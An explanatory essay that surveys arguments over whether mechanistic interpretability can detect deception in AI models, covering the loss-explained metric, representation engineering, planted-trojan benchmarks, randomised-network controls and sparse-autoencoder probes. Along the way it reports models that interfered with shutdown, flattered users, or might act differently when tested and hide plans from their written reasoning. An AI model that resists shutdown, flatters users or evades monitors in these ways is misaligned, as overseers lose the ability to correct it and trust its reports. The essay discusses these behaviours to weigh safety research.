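These differences matter because a small team could read the shortest version, though it might not understand it. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish 100 million words in a little over two years, 1.6 billion in about 36, and 20 billion in about 450. But Greenblatt didn't require anyone to read the whole explanation. He allowed that it could exist only implicitly, with the relevant part worked out when someone asks a question, and he agreed that AI systems would probably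 have to do much of the work. His more serious complaint is that researchers have explained far too little, and that the usual way of scoring explanations hides this.

### Why half of the loss can be much less than half of the model

A language model's *loss* is a score for how badly it predicts text. To grade an explanation of one component, researchers can replace the component with a simple program that does only what the explanation describes, then measure the loss again. They also measure it with the component's output fixed at its average, which removes most of what the component contributed. The share of the loss explained is the share of this damage that the program repairs:

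(loss with the average − loss with the program) ÷ (loss with the average − original loss)

Early improvements in a model take much less compute than later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in training compute halves a model's error, and that replacing the model with a crude substitute raises the error to that of a model trained with one unit of compute.

| Training compute | Error | Share of the loss explained at this level |
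|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0% |
| 10 | 4 | 57% |
| 100 | 2 | 86% |
| 900 | 1.03 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% |

An explanation that scores 57% here performs like a model trained with 1% of the compute, and it has to score 99.5% to perform like one trained with 90%. This is why Greenblatt thinks his standard would require explaining well above 99% of the loss. His real example was a study of curve detectors, which are neurons in a vision model that respond to curved lines. The study's explanation accounted for about 50% of the loss, which he thought was probably well under 10% of the bits.

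Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, made a similar point in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Measured by loss, the smallest version of GPT-2 is already most of the way to GPT-4, so researchers could explain a large share of GPT-4's loss without learning anything about the abilities that GPT-2 lacks. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the numbers. An explanation that covered 90% might leave out everything that worries people.

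The participants also argued about neurons that respond to French text. Models have several of these neurons, and Greenblatt doubted that they could all be doing the same thing. If each one does something more specific, saying that it "detects French" is true but leaves out most of what makes it useful to the model.

Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was a part of GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words from earlier in the text. A broad description of that behaviour accounted for 77% of the component's effect on the loss, and a more specific one for 30–40%. Shlegeris didn't consider 30–40% a complete explanation, and thought the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability". Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed 99%, because he expected models to consist of many dull rules of thumb that interact in strange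 ways.

But he didn't accept that it needed 99%. He found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, but argued that much of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and that researchers could study those places. Greenblatt considered a version of this idea for programming problems. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of interview-level problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, he thought an explanation good enough to solve 40% would be impressive. He feared that reaching 40% would be about as hard as reaching 98% on ordinary text, because so much of the model is involved in writing a program.

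A correct explanation can also score badly, because replacing one component may put the rest of the network into a state it never normally enters and make it perform poorly. The sceptics asked why anyone should blame a bad score on the replacement rather than the explanation. The dialogue mentions one way to check: retrain the rest of the model around the replacement and see whether the loss recovers.

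Greenblatt and Shlegeris are right that explaining "50% of the loss" doesn't mean being halfway to a full explanation. But 99% may not be the right target either, because the loss is an average over ordinary text. Deception that occurs once in a million words would barely affect that average, so an explanation could score 99.9% and miss it, while another could score 20% and include it. Greenblatt partly acknowledged this when he said that a lower-scoring explanation might cover some of what is special about GPT-4, but that the score wouldn't show this. As a more modest test, he suggested explaining arbitrary components of the second-smallest GPT-2 well enough to match the smallest, and said he would be very impressed if anyone managed it.

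### Complex systems and rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott call a model a complex system, in which many weak connections between components produce behaviour that a few of those components would not show. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain what people do one neuron at a time. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces may have responded to many small influences without being able to name any of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model reasons in steps a person could follow.

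Hendrycks and Hiscott think that researchers ideally want an explanation that fits into a person's short-term memory, which they put at about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller one. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved that problem long ago.

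Hendrycks and Hiscott object that a summary of a model's main features would leave out the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those situations. They cite Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who found that people trying to explain things look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

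Hendrycks and Hiscott's one-paragraph standard is a million times stricter than Greenblatt's. Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte makes it a billion times shorter, whereas Greenblatt asked for an explanation 1,000 times shorter. Nobody understands an airliner from one paragraph, but engineers can maintain airliners because each can consult the relevant chapter of a long manual. This works only if the chapters make sense separately. The more important part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is therefore the claim about complex systems, which implies that a model's parts might not make sense on their own. Greenblatt's test with randomly chosen parts would measure whether they do.

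Hinton also conflates explaining a whole network with explaining one of its decisions. A set of rules for recognising every pedestrian would replace the network, but an explanation of one decision would not. If a model gets from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to the euro, a researcher who finds those two steps can explain that answer in a sentence, without finding rules for answering every question. Other decisions may have no short explanation, like the driver's choice of a parking space. Researchers have to find out by experiment how many decisions are of each kind.

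The point about rare cases is harder to answer. If a developer wants to be sure that a model never does something, a summary of what it usually does won't be enough. But every other method that works from a sample of cases has the same limitation, including the one Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

### The record of failed techniques

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their theory with a history of techniques that excited people and then disappointed them. They begin in 2015 with feature visualisation, in which researchers produce images to show what activates a neuron. Some neurons seemed to respond to recognisable things such as whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things, and the images were often too strange to interpret.

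Their next example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's decision. In a study they date to 2020, researchers set layers of a network to random values, which destroys what those layers have learned. The maps barely changed, so they can't have been showing what the layers had learned. This result is damning for the technique tested, which a caption in the website edition of the essay identifies as guided backpropagation. Other techniques for making saliency maps would have to fail the same test before the criticism applied to them. Saliency maps also don't identify a network's components or what those components compute, so their failure is a reason to be careful with persuasive pictures, but only indirectly a reason to doubt mechanistic interpretability.

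The third example is a 2021 study of the language model BERT. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and found a convincing pattern, but in a different dataset the neuron responded most to another kind of sentence. Superposition would predict something like this, since a neuron that helps represent several features may show a different one in each dataset. The same problem could affect SAE entries, because researchers also base their descriptions of those entries on the texts that activate them.

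The Chinchilla study is the closest to current mechanistic interpretability research. In 2023, a DeepMind team applied the field's methods to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in a particular task. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this took months of intensive work, and that the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. They count this against the field, and it is evidence that the work takes a lot of labor. But the study was also a partial success on a model hundreds of times larger than the GPT-2 that researchers had used for the Mary and John circuit. The time it took would be a decisive objection only if nobody could automate the work.

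Their last example is SAEs, which did worse than a simple baseline when Google DeepMind's researchers used them to detect harmful intent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from this record that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They chose failures and mixed results as examples, so the examples don't establish this. An estimate of how often the research succeeds would also have to count successes, such as the chess concepts from AlphaZero that human players learned. The examples do show that researchers have repeatedly believed an explanation before testing it on new data or on a randomised network.

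Hendrycks and Hiscott published the essay in two editions, which differ on whether Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole or only one technique. The newsletter begins by saying that the company had announced in March 2025 that it was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". The website instead says that Google DeepMind *researchers* announced they were deprioritising work on SAEs, "their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability". The website's version is more plausible, since Nanda was still running the company's mechanistic interpretability team that July, and the newsletter itself later says that DeepMind had deprioritised SAEs.

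### Representation engineering as the alternative

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to keep looking inside models, but to start from the top, with representation engineering. This approach, which Hendrycks helped create, studies patterns across many neurons.

To find a pattern for honesty, for example, a researcher might run a model on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they call for an honest or a dishonest answer. The researcher records the activations and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. This direction can then be used to detect honesty in new activations, as with a linear probe. Adding it to the activations, or subtracting it, can make the model behave more or less honestly. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Hendrycks and his colleagues have used such methods to make models more honest and harder to attack, to change their values, and to make them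 unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses.

Their main argument for working at this level is that removing an entire layer often changes a model's behaviour very little. They infer that individual components matter less than how they are organised. But a circuit is a description of how components are organised, so this is an objection to studying neurons one at a time, which many researchers had already given up. Other layers could also be doing the same work as the removed one, in which case that layer may still have been important.

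A more awkward problem is that a single direction for honesty is an extremely short summary of how a model handles honesty, so if short explanations lose the rare cases, this one should too. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that engineers don't need an explanation if they can set a safety objective and measure directly whether the model meets it. But engineers can measure this only on the cases they try, and a model that behaves differently in an untested situation would pass. Segerie raised a related doubt in a footnote, wondering whether someone who took the difference between a deceptive model's activations on a joyful prompt and on a sad one would end up with a joyful deceptive model.

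Unlearning shows what can go wrong when engineers change a model without knowing how the change works. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Nanda suggested that the field of unlearning should be called knowledge suppression. He compared it to a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model would give directions to the tower by train to Rome. But the edit had apparently added a very strong association with Rome without removing the one with Paris. When someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome".

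Nanda was criticising unlearning in general, so his remarks don't show that representation engineers failed. But the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it matters for the use they claim, because someone with full control of a model can remove a suppressing mechanism much more easily than they can recreate knowledge that is gone. A developer who wants to release a model without knowledge of biological weapons needs to find out whether that knowledge was removed or only suppressed, and a change in the model's answers may not be enough to tell.

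Top-down and bottom-up work may be less distinct than the essay suggests. A commenter under the newsletter edition described an experiment on a small model that had received extra training on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of 15 features introduced by this training, 13 had almost no effect when removed. But when the commenter grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. This is one unreviewed result from someone promoting a paper, but it suggests that researchers might find the larger patterns Hendrycks and Hiscott want by starting from small parts.

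### Whether one question needs the whole explanation

Concluding from all this that mechanistic interpretability isn't useful also requires assuming that researchers need to explain most of a model before they can answer an important question about it. Whether they do depends on the question. They can show that a model is deceptive by finding one convincing case, but to show that it isn't, they have to rule out deception everywhere, including in the parts they don't understand.

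The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* also make this distinction. Like Segerie, they warn that harmless parts could combine to deceive people, so even an explanation of the entire model might not rule out deceptive alignment. They think the evidence is unlikely to reduce the odds of deceptive alignment more than tenfold. But interpretability might show researchers how to construct a situation in which a deceptive model would try to take over, and the attempt would be strong evidence of deception.

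A tenfold reduction in the odds would still be very useful. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a model was deceptive would lower that estimate to about 2.4%. That is too high for a developer who wants to rely on this evidence alone, but few single safety measures could lower it as much.

In a 2024 exchange with Greenblatt, a respondent replied that an auditor might only have to recognise when the circuits for deception were active, which might mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. In a trillion-parameter model that is a million parameters, and at Greenblatt's original rate the explanation would run to 100 words. But researchers would first have to find the right million, and couldn't rule out another million elsewhere. The respondent also thought that a method meant to keep working when used in training might require explaining nearly the whole network.

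Oliver Habryka, who moderated the 2023 dialogue, proposed a use of this limited kind. Researchers could ask a model an innocent-looking question related to escaping human control and see whether neurons associated with murder and deception became active. This would miss most deception, but a positive result would be informative. He was told that a probe trained to detect murder and deception would do this more simply. That may well be true, but it has nothing to do with the size of an explanation. Greenblatt's original comment also relies on a comparison with simpler methods. He saw no easier way for bottom-up work to answer a question such as whether a model is deceptive if it had to compete with simpler top-down methods. His claim that bottom-up work must explain almost everything is thus partly a claim that other methods already provide the easy, partial answers, which is Segerie's comparison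 again.

The length of an explanation also depends on the terms in which researchers write it. In the comments under the dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq gave the example of a network that draws animals using fifty variables, such as size, furriness and length of tail. An SAE trained on its activations might produce entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". The list could grow to thousands of entries and still miss the fifty variables the network uses, with which it could also draw a unicorn. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model does so many different things that a list of the variables for every task would also be enormous. Neither showed which description fits real language models, but Bushnaq's example shows that an explanation may be very long because researchers have chosen the wrong terms.

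The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that researchers could make progress without a full explanation by looking for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of the model's behaviour. They could then rule out everything else as irrelevant to that behaviour, even before they understood how the variables worked. Rohin Shah answered that people who look for circuits already do this, and that the hard part is reaching something like 99% with only a few components. Wentworth agreed that 99% was a reasonable everyday standard, so his proposal reduces how much of the model researchers have to explain but not how accurate they have to be.

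Hendrycks and Hiscott treat complexity as a reason to give up on detailed explanations. Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* suggests that a language model may be complex in the same way as the bridge in his example, with levels that researchers can study separately. The lowest level might contain induction and the association of names. The next might contain the representation of a chess position or the parsing of a complicated sentence, and the one above that some basic steps of logical thought that nobody has identified yet. If deception belongs near the top, a researcher could look for it there without a full explanation of the levels below.

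Vaintrob admits that it may be hard to prove that the levels are separate. He adds that a safety technique that relies on an unproven assumption is still a success if it happens to make a model safe. This is true, but developers have to decide whether to release the model before they know if the technique worked. Vaintrob is most sympathetic to a different objection, that dangerous AI may arrive before researchers have even crude tools for tracking deception. That objection would apply even if the explanation turned out to be small.

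An older argument, made in the 2022 post *The limited upside of interpretability*, is that no explanation of a complex AI's internals could let people predict in detail what it will do. The post borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology. A system is irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run, unlike the Earth's orbit, where astronomers can calculate the planet's position in a million years without simulating every day in between. The post argues that an advanced AI interacting with the world will probably be irreducible, and that the only reliable predictions about it will be limited ones made with rough models.

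A commenter called Erik replied that safety may require only rough predictions. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might notice that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment, change the result of that check, and see whether the model starts trying to cheat people. Erik called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out. The post's author agreed that detailed prediction was hopeless and was only somewhat pessimistic about the rest.

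By 2025, Nanda had himself given up on the most ambitious version of the field, telling Wiblin that he no longer saw a realistic path to understanding models deeply and reliably in time. He described the change as a move from a low chance of something enormously important to a high chance of something moderately important. He didn't expect any method to find deceptive AI very reliably, but he thought a moderately reliable one would be "incredibly helpful" as one layer of protection among several.

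One of his team's own studies shows how little explanation some questions need. Some models had interfered with attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. A researcher on the team read the models' written reasoning and found that they seemed to interpret their instructions as requiring them to finish their maths problems first. The resistance disappeared when the team told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The team had accounted for the behaviour without explaining any of the models' internals, as Segerie would have predicted.

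Wiblin put it to Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% or 99% of a model, the deception could be in the rest. Nanda proposed combining methods. Two safeguards that each miss one case in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if they fail independently. But a model that knows how its developers test it might behave well in behavioural tests and also keep its plans out of its written reasoning, so that both safeguards fail at once. An incomplete tool for reading activations would then be worth having if it still caught some of those cases.

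## The demand that interpretability pass the same tests as other tools

An incomplete tool for reading activations is worth having only if it catches something other methods miss, and developers have to test it to find out. Stephen Casper made this demand of the whole field in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts he began in February 2023. He asked why engineers weren't already using interpretability tools on real problems if researchers wanted interpretability to help align very capable systems.

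### Casper's engineering standard

Casper judges an interpretation by how useful it is. Suppose a researcher generates an image that strongly activates one neuron in an image classifier, and the image looks like a dog. Calling the neuron a "dog neuron" is still only a guess. If it also responds to photographs of dogs, that is better evidence, but it could still be doing something more complicated. Casper is satisfied only when the researcher uses the interpretation, for example by removing the neuron and checking how this affects the network's behaviour.

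Casper lists three kinds of task that could show an interpretability tool is useful. The tool could help people predict how a network will handle new inputs, change what the network does by editing its parameters, or replace the network with a simpler program that does the same job. In each case the tool has to compete with whatever else an engineer could use. Casper objects to "grading on a curve", in which researchers make allowances for interpretability methods that they wouldn't make for other tools.

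Casper's example is a 2017 study of feature visualisation by Chris Olah and colleagues, who checked the generated images against the dataset pictures that most activated each neuron. Casper asked why people shouldn't just use those pictures. In a later experiment by other researchers, people predicted neurons' responses better from such pictures than from the generated images. A commenter replied that several neurons can respond to similar pictures, and that the generated images can show which aspect each neuron responds to. Casper accepted that the generated images could add something, but still wanted someone to test them on a task.

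He had other complaints about mechanistic work in particular:

- **Cherry-picking.** The images at the top of the 2017 study look like recognisable things, but typical images made with the same technique are much harder to describe. If researchers publish only their best cases, the field will favour methods with a good best case, whereas safety depends on the average or the worst one.
- **Toy problems.** Researchers had mostly explained small networks, or small parts of networks, doing tasks for which a person could easily guess the algorithm. Engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can.
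- **Human effort.** Experts had worked out these explanations by hand. Casper thought that automating the search for hypotheses was the only mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise. One commenter thought this went too far, since people could stay involved as long as the labour grew much more slowly than the network.

Casper also warned against being impressed by a circuit just because it performs a task. Researchers have made networks perform tasks by only deleting parameters, so a subnetwork's ability to do something is weak evidence that the full network does it the same way.

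To avoid cherry-picking evidence, Casper looked up every paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in its title. He found four, and judged that none had tested its method on anything of practical value. Four papers is a very small sample, and a title search misses most work on the subject. He also named exceptions to his complaints, including two studies so thorough that he saw little room to doubt their explanations, and admitted to using weak measures in one of his own papers. His case is strongest as a complaint about how researchers tested their methods, and it doesn't establish that the methods would have failed better tests.

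### Looking for planted flaws

Researchers usually can't check whether an explanation of a network is correct, because nobody knows the right answer. Casper and his colleagues got around this by planting *trojans* in a network, hidden flaws that make it misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They then showed people the output of an interpretability tool and asked them to identify the trigger in a multiple-choice test. Casper discussed this benchmark with Filan in May 2023.

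The team tried nine tools on twelve trojans. All nine generate inputs that show what a network responds to. Casper knew of no other suitable tools, because most can analyse a network only on existing examples, which may not contain the trigger. Several of the nine did badly, including three of the four versions of feature visualisation. Even the better ones led people to the right answer less than half the time on average. People did best when they could use all nine.

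This is a reasonable imitation of an auditor's problem, since ordinary testing would miss a flaw whose trigger isn't in the test data. It is easier than real auditing in one way, because the correct answer was always on the list. The results also provide little evidence about circuits, which none of the nine tools is designed to find.

Anthropic ran a more ambitious test of the same type in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. A tool that passes such tests can find at least some flaws that its users didn't plant. It might still miss flaws that arise on their own in training, if those flaws look different inside the network. An auditor also needs to know how often the tool raises a false alarm, so some of the test models should have no planted flaw.

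### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs. The paper, about the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and he scored it the same day in *EIS XIII*. The full list is still available on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, under the title *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

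| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate an SAE entry look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked entries up or down and observe the effect | 95% | Yes |
| Show with chosen examples that some useful type of task is possible | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
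| Use an SAE to strip a model of abilities that the SAE's training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, as well as other methods could | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a flaw that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards | 15% | No |
| Make a model more robust by training it against disturbances to its SAE entries | 10% | No |
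| Make edits that nobody had chosen by looking at the SAE first | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* points for each thing it didn't, where *p* was his probability that the paper would do it. It earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 for the first three and lost 1.00 on the other seven, for a total of −0.74. The score equals the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74.

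Casper called the paper full of brilliant experiments but said that it had "underperformed" his expectations. The result was unremarkable by his own odds. If the ten outcomes were independent, those odds implied about a one in three chance that the paper would do none of the last seven. The outcomes probably weren't independent, since a team that can do one of these things is more likely to manage another, and that makes seven failures even more likely. He had also written that two of the seven, the fine-tuning and the removal of abilities, wouldn't really be interpretability.

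The list is more informative than the score. Researchers had already done things like the first three items, and Casper had said in advance that none of them would show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. In the comments, someone asked why steering the model by turning entries up or down didn't count as a practical task. Casper objected that the researchers had chosen their edits after seeing which entries were clear, instead of starting with a fixed list of edits and trying to make them. He also objected that they hadn't compared SAEs with any other way of changing a model, though he conceded that a fair comparison would be hard because training an SAE in the first place takes so much computing power.

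Anthropic had a partial answer to the second objection. According to the blog post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the paper pointed out that researchers need to train the dictionary only once for each model, that searching it takes little compute, and that, unlike a linear probe, it can find things nobody was looking for. If SAEs are mainly useful for these unexpected findings, testing them on a fixed list of edits will undervalue them. But researchers can also test for unexpected findings by planting flaws and not telling the searchers what they are.

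Another commenter thought that Casper was too harsh on a company for checking whether a technique works at scale, since independent researchers could run many of the experiments he wanted but not that one. Casper later published a second list, of eight predictions, and Rohin Shah objected that a team that achieved any one of them would probably write a paper about just that. Casper's probabilities for the eight added up to 1.65, so a paper that achieved only one would have scored −0.65. Casper promised not to complain much about a paper that did one thing really well.

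The question on Manifold was whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the original ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved "no" in June 2025. The question's creator had presumed the answer was no and invited people to argue otherwise. Three of the ten had already happened, so the answer means only that fewer than five of the other seven followed.

### Explanations of random networks

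In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it compared so many places that some matched by chance and didn't correct for this. Méloux, Dirupo and two colleagues, who work at a French university and an American medical school, argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has a similar problem. They cite earlier studies in which saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit-finding methods all gave plausible results on networks with random weights.

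A randomised network hasn't learned anything, so an explanation of what it has learned must be wrong. In the paper's opening example, the team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised version of BERT. A simple probe on the activations could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. This can happen because different words still produce different activations in a random network, and the probe can learn which differences go with positive reviews.

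The remedy they suggest is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and see how often it does as well as on the trained one:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe on a trained model distinguishes deceptive answers from honest ones 80% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A researcher makes 19 copies of the model with randomized weights and trains a new probe on each. Three of these probes reach 80% or more, so *p* is (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 19), or 0.20. This is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher can't claim that the original probe depends on anything the model learned. It may be detecting only the wording of the answers. If none of the 19 had reached 80%, *p* would have been 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, just meeting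 the threshold.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 20 randomised networks each time, and only some of the findings passed. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not distinguishable from those on the randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In a different language model, probes for the location of places did better on the trained network than on the randomised ones by the final layers.

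With only twenty random copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer has to beat every copy to pass. A failure might only mean that the test was too weak to detect a real difference. Testing every layer also brings back the original salmon problem. BERT has 12 layers, so the simplest correction for multiple comparisons would require each layer to reach a *p* of 0.05 ÷ 12, which takes at least 239 random copies.

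Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar". Passing it shows that a result depends on training, but several incompatible explanations can pass. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, each of which can produce some behaviour on its own. One researcher may find a circuit that contains only the first pathway, and another may find a circuit that contains only the second. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but if it is dangerous, disabling only one of them won't stop it. Méloux and colleagues think that most common questions in interpretability have this problem, and they want researchers to report how uncertain their explanations are, as researchers do in clinical trials.

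Casper's standard and the salmon test can give different results. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews doesn't care whether a probe would work just as well on a random network. An auditor looking for deception should care, because a probe that only responds to wording could miss a model that words its lies like honest answers. An explanation may also be true of the trained network and pass the salmon test, yet be of no use to anyone.

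### A checklist for useful research

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad and colleagues turn Casper's complaint into a standard for judging papers. Most of the team works at universities, and one member is at Google DeepMind. They call a piece of work actionable if it leads people to take decisions that they would not otherwise have taken, for purposes outside interpretability. They judge it by how precisely the researchers describe the action and by how well they have tested whether the action helps. Their checklist asks researchers to:

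1. choose a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve;
2. decide who would use the result, such as a developer, a doctor or a regulator;
3. state what that person could do with it;
4. carry out the action themselves, where possible, and measure the effect;
5. use large models and realistic data;
6. check that the result beats standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, holds in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities alone and makes sense to its users.

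Under this standard, the early work on circuits scores low on both counts, though Orgad and colleagues still consider it necessary. The chess concepts from AlphaZero and an audit in which Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations score high on both counts.

They blame the lack of such work largely on incentives. A conference may accept a paper because its method is new, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. The field's critics also face a practical obstacle, since most of these methods need a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private.

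Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is also evidence that an explanation is correct. It is some evidence, but an intervention can seem to work for the wrong reason. One example is the edit that made a language model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

A study can also meet the whole checklist without making anything safer, because Orgad and colleagues deliberately count better performance as well as safety. Casper made a related distinction in a late addition to his sequence, ranking "net safety benefit" above "useful engineering". He thought the field had barely reached useful engineering, with the chess study, and had not reached a net safety benefit. For safety, regulators would most want proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, a problem Orgad and colleagues describe as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

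### Whether a young science has to be useful

Christopher Potts of Stanford thinks the sceptics overlook what interpretability has already achieved. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which he wrote in August 2025 for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, gives several examples. In 2013, two researchers built a better image classifier by using a new way to see what an existing one responded to. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of an alternative to the usual language model design. Engineers studied how models keep track of word order, found the limits of the existing method and replaced it, which helped make today's very long prompts possible.

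These are real improvements, but Potts counts a lot as interpretability, including the informal analysis engineers do while fixing a model. Casper never denied that engineers learn from looking at their models. In an earlier discussion with Casper, Potts had offered a similar example of useful engineering, a fine-tuning method that grew out of experiments on models' internal representations. Casper wasn't convinced, because the experiments had inspired the method in a general way but hadn't supplied a specific finding about a mechanism that the method used. Several of Potts's examples would probably fail that stricter test too.

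They are also mostly about making models more capable. Potts concedes that he has no success story on safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem with further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would still invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

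Potts adds that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant too. His list leaves out dismissed fields that never became useful. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, makes the argument without relying on past successes. He says nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to something people can act on, so researchers should follow their curiosity. Ngo had told Segerie much the same. Orgad and colleagues don't disagree with Bau, since they ask the field to track usefulness without requiring it of every paper.

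Casper doesn't disagree either. He thought safety researchers should keep doing exploratory work and experimenting with toy models, but objected that this made up most of the field. He also wanted researchers doing this work to be able to explain how it might lead to a practical method, and to check that somebody was working on the other steps. That is a much weaker demand than asking each study to beat a baseline, and it is hard to see why a defender of basic science would refuse it if the research is meant to improve safety.

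Some researchers at the labs have accepted the stronger demand for tools that are supposed to work already. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose co-authors include Nanda, argue that if SAEs really improve people's understanding of networks, they should improve performance on a "real, hard-to-fake" task. The usual measures, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds a model's activations, are easy to improve without understanding anything better. Shah had made a similar point to Segerie, that practical tasks expose misunderstandings. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* calls such applications the main way to get real-world feedback, and concludes that further work on SAEs in their current form needs more successful applications to justify it. It also acknowledges that many scientific advances took years to pay off, so researchers with a promising idea for a better kind of SAE can reasonably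 pursue it, as long as they don't mistake their hope for evidence that current SAEs work.

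## Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for a successful application of SAEs in probing. Engineers already use ordinary probes, so SAEs could be compared with an established method. Two of the five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, where their team ran a similar test at about the same time.

### What an SAE probe does differently

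An ordinary linear probe puts a weight on every activation at one layer of the model, or several thousand weights in a model like Gemma-2-9B. To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the training texts through an SAE and compared each entry's average activation on texts with the property and texts without it. They kept the 16 or 128 entries with the largest differences and trained a classifier on those alone.

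An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so an SAE probe starts with less information than an ordinary one. Researchers hoped it would still do better when data are poor, though nobody expected it to with plenty of clean data. A probe with thousands of weights and only twenty examples can easily find a combination of activations that separates the two groups by chance. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features has fewer such combinations available. It should also be less likely to learn from wrong labels, because fitting a mistake usually takes an odd combination of activations. And if the features represent the concept itself, the probe should keep working on new kinds of text.

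### The MIT-led study

The team collected 113 datasets, each made up of texts labeled with the answers to a yes-or-no question. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

If researchers try many SAE probes and report the best, that probe may look good by luck. The team avoided this by imagining an engineer who has five standard classifiers. For each dataset, the engineer tries all five, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on fresh test data. The engineer then repeats the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. The change in test score shows how much SAEs help the engineer, and it can be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE probe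 scores 0.91 in validation and the best standard classifier scores 0.90, so the engineer chooses the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.88 on the test data and the standard classifier scores 0.90, adding SAEs has lowered the engineer's test score by 0.02.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

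- **Scarce data:** they cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
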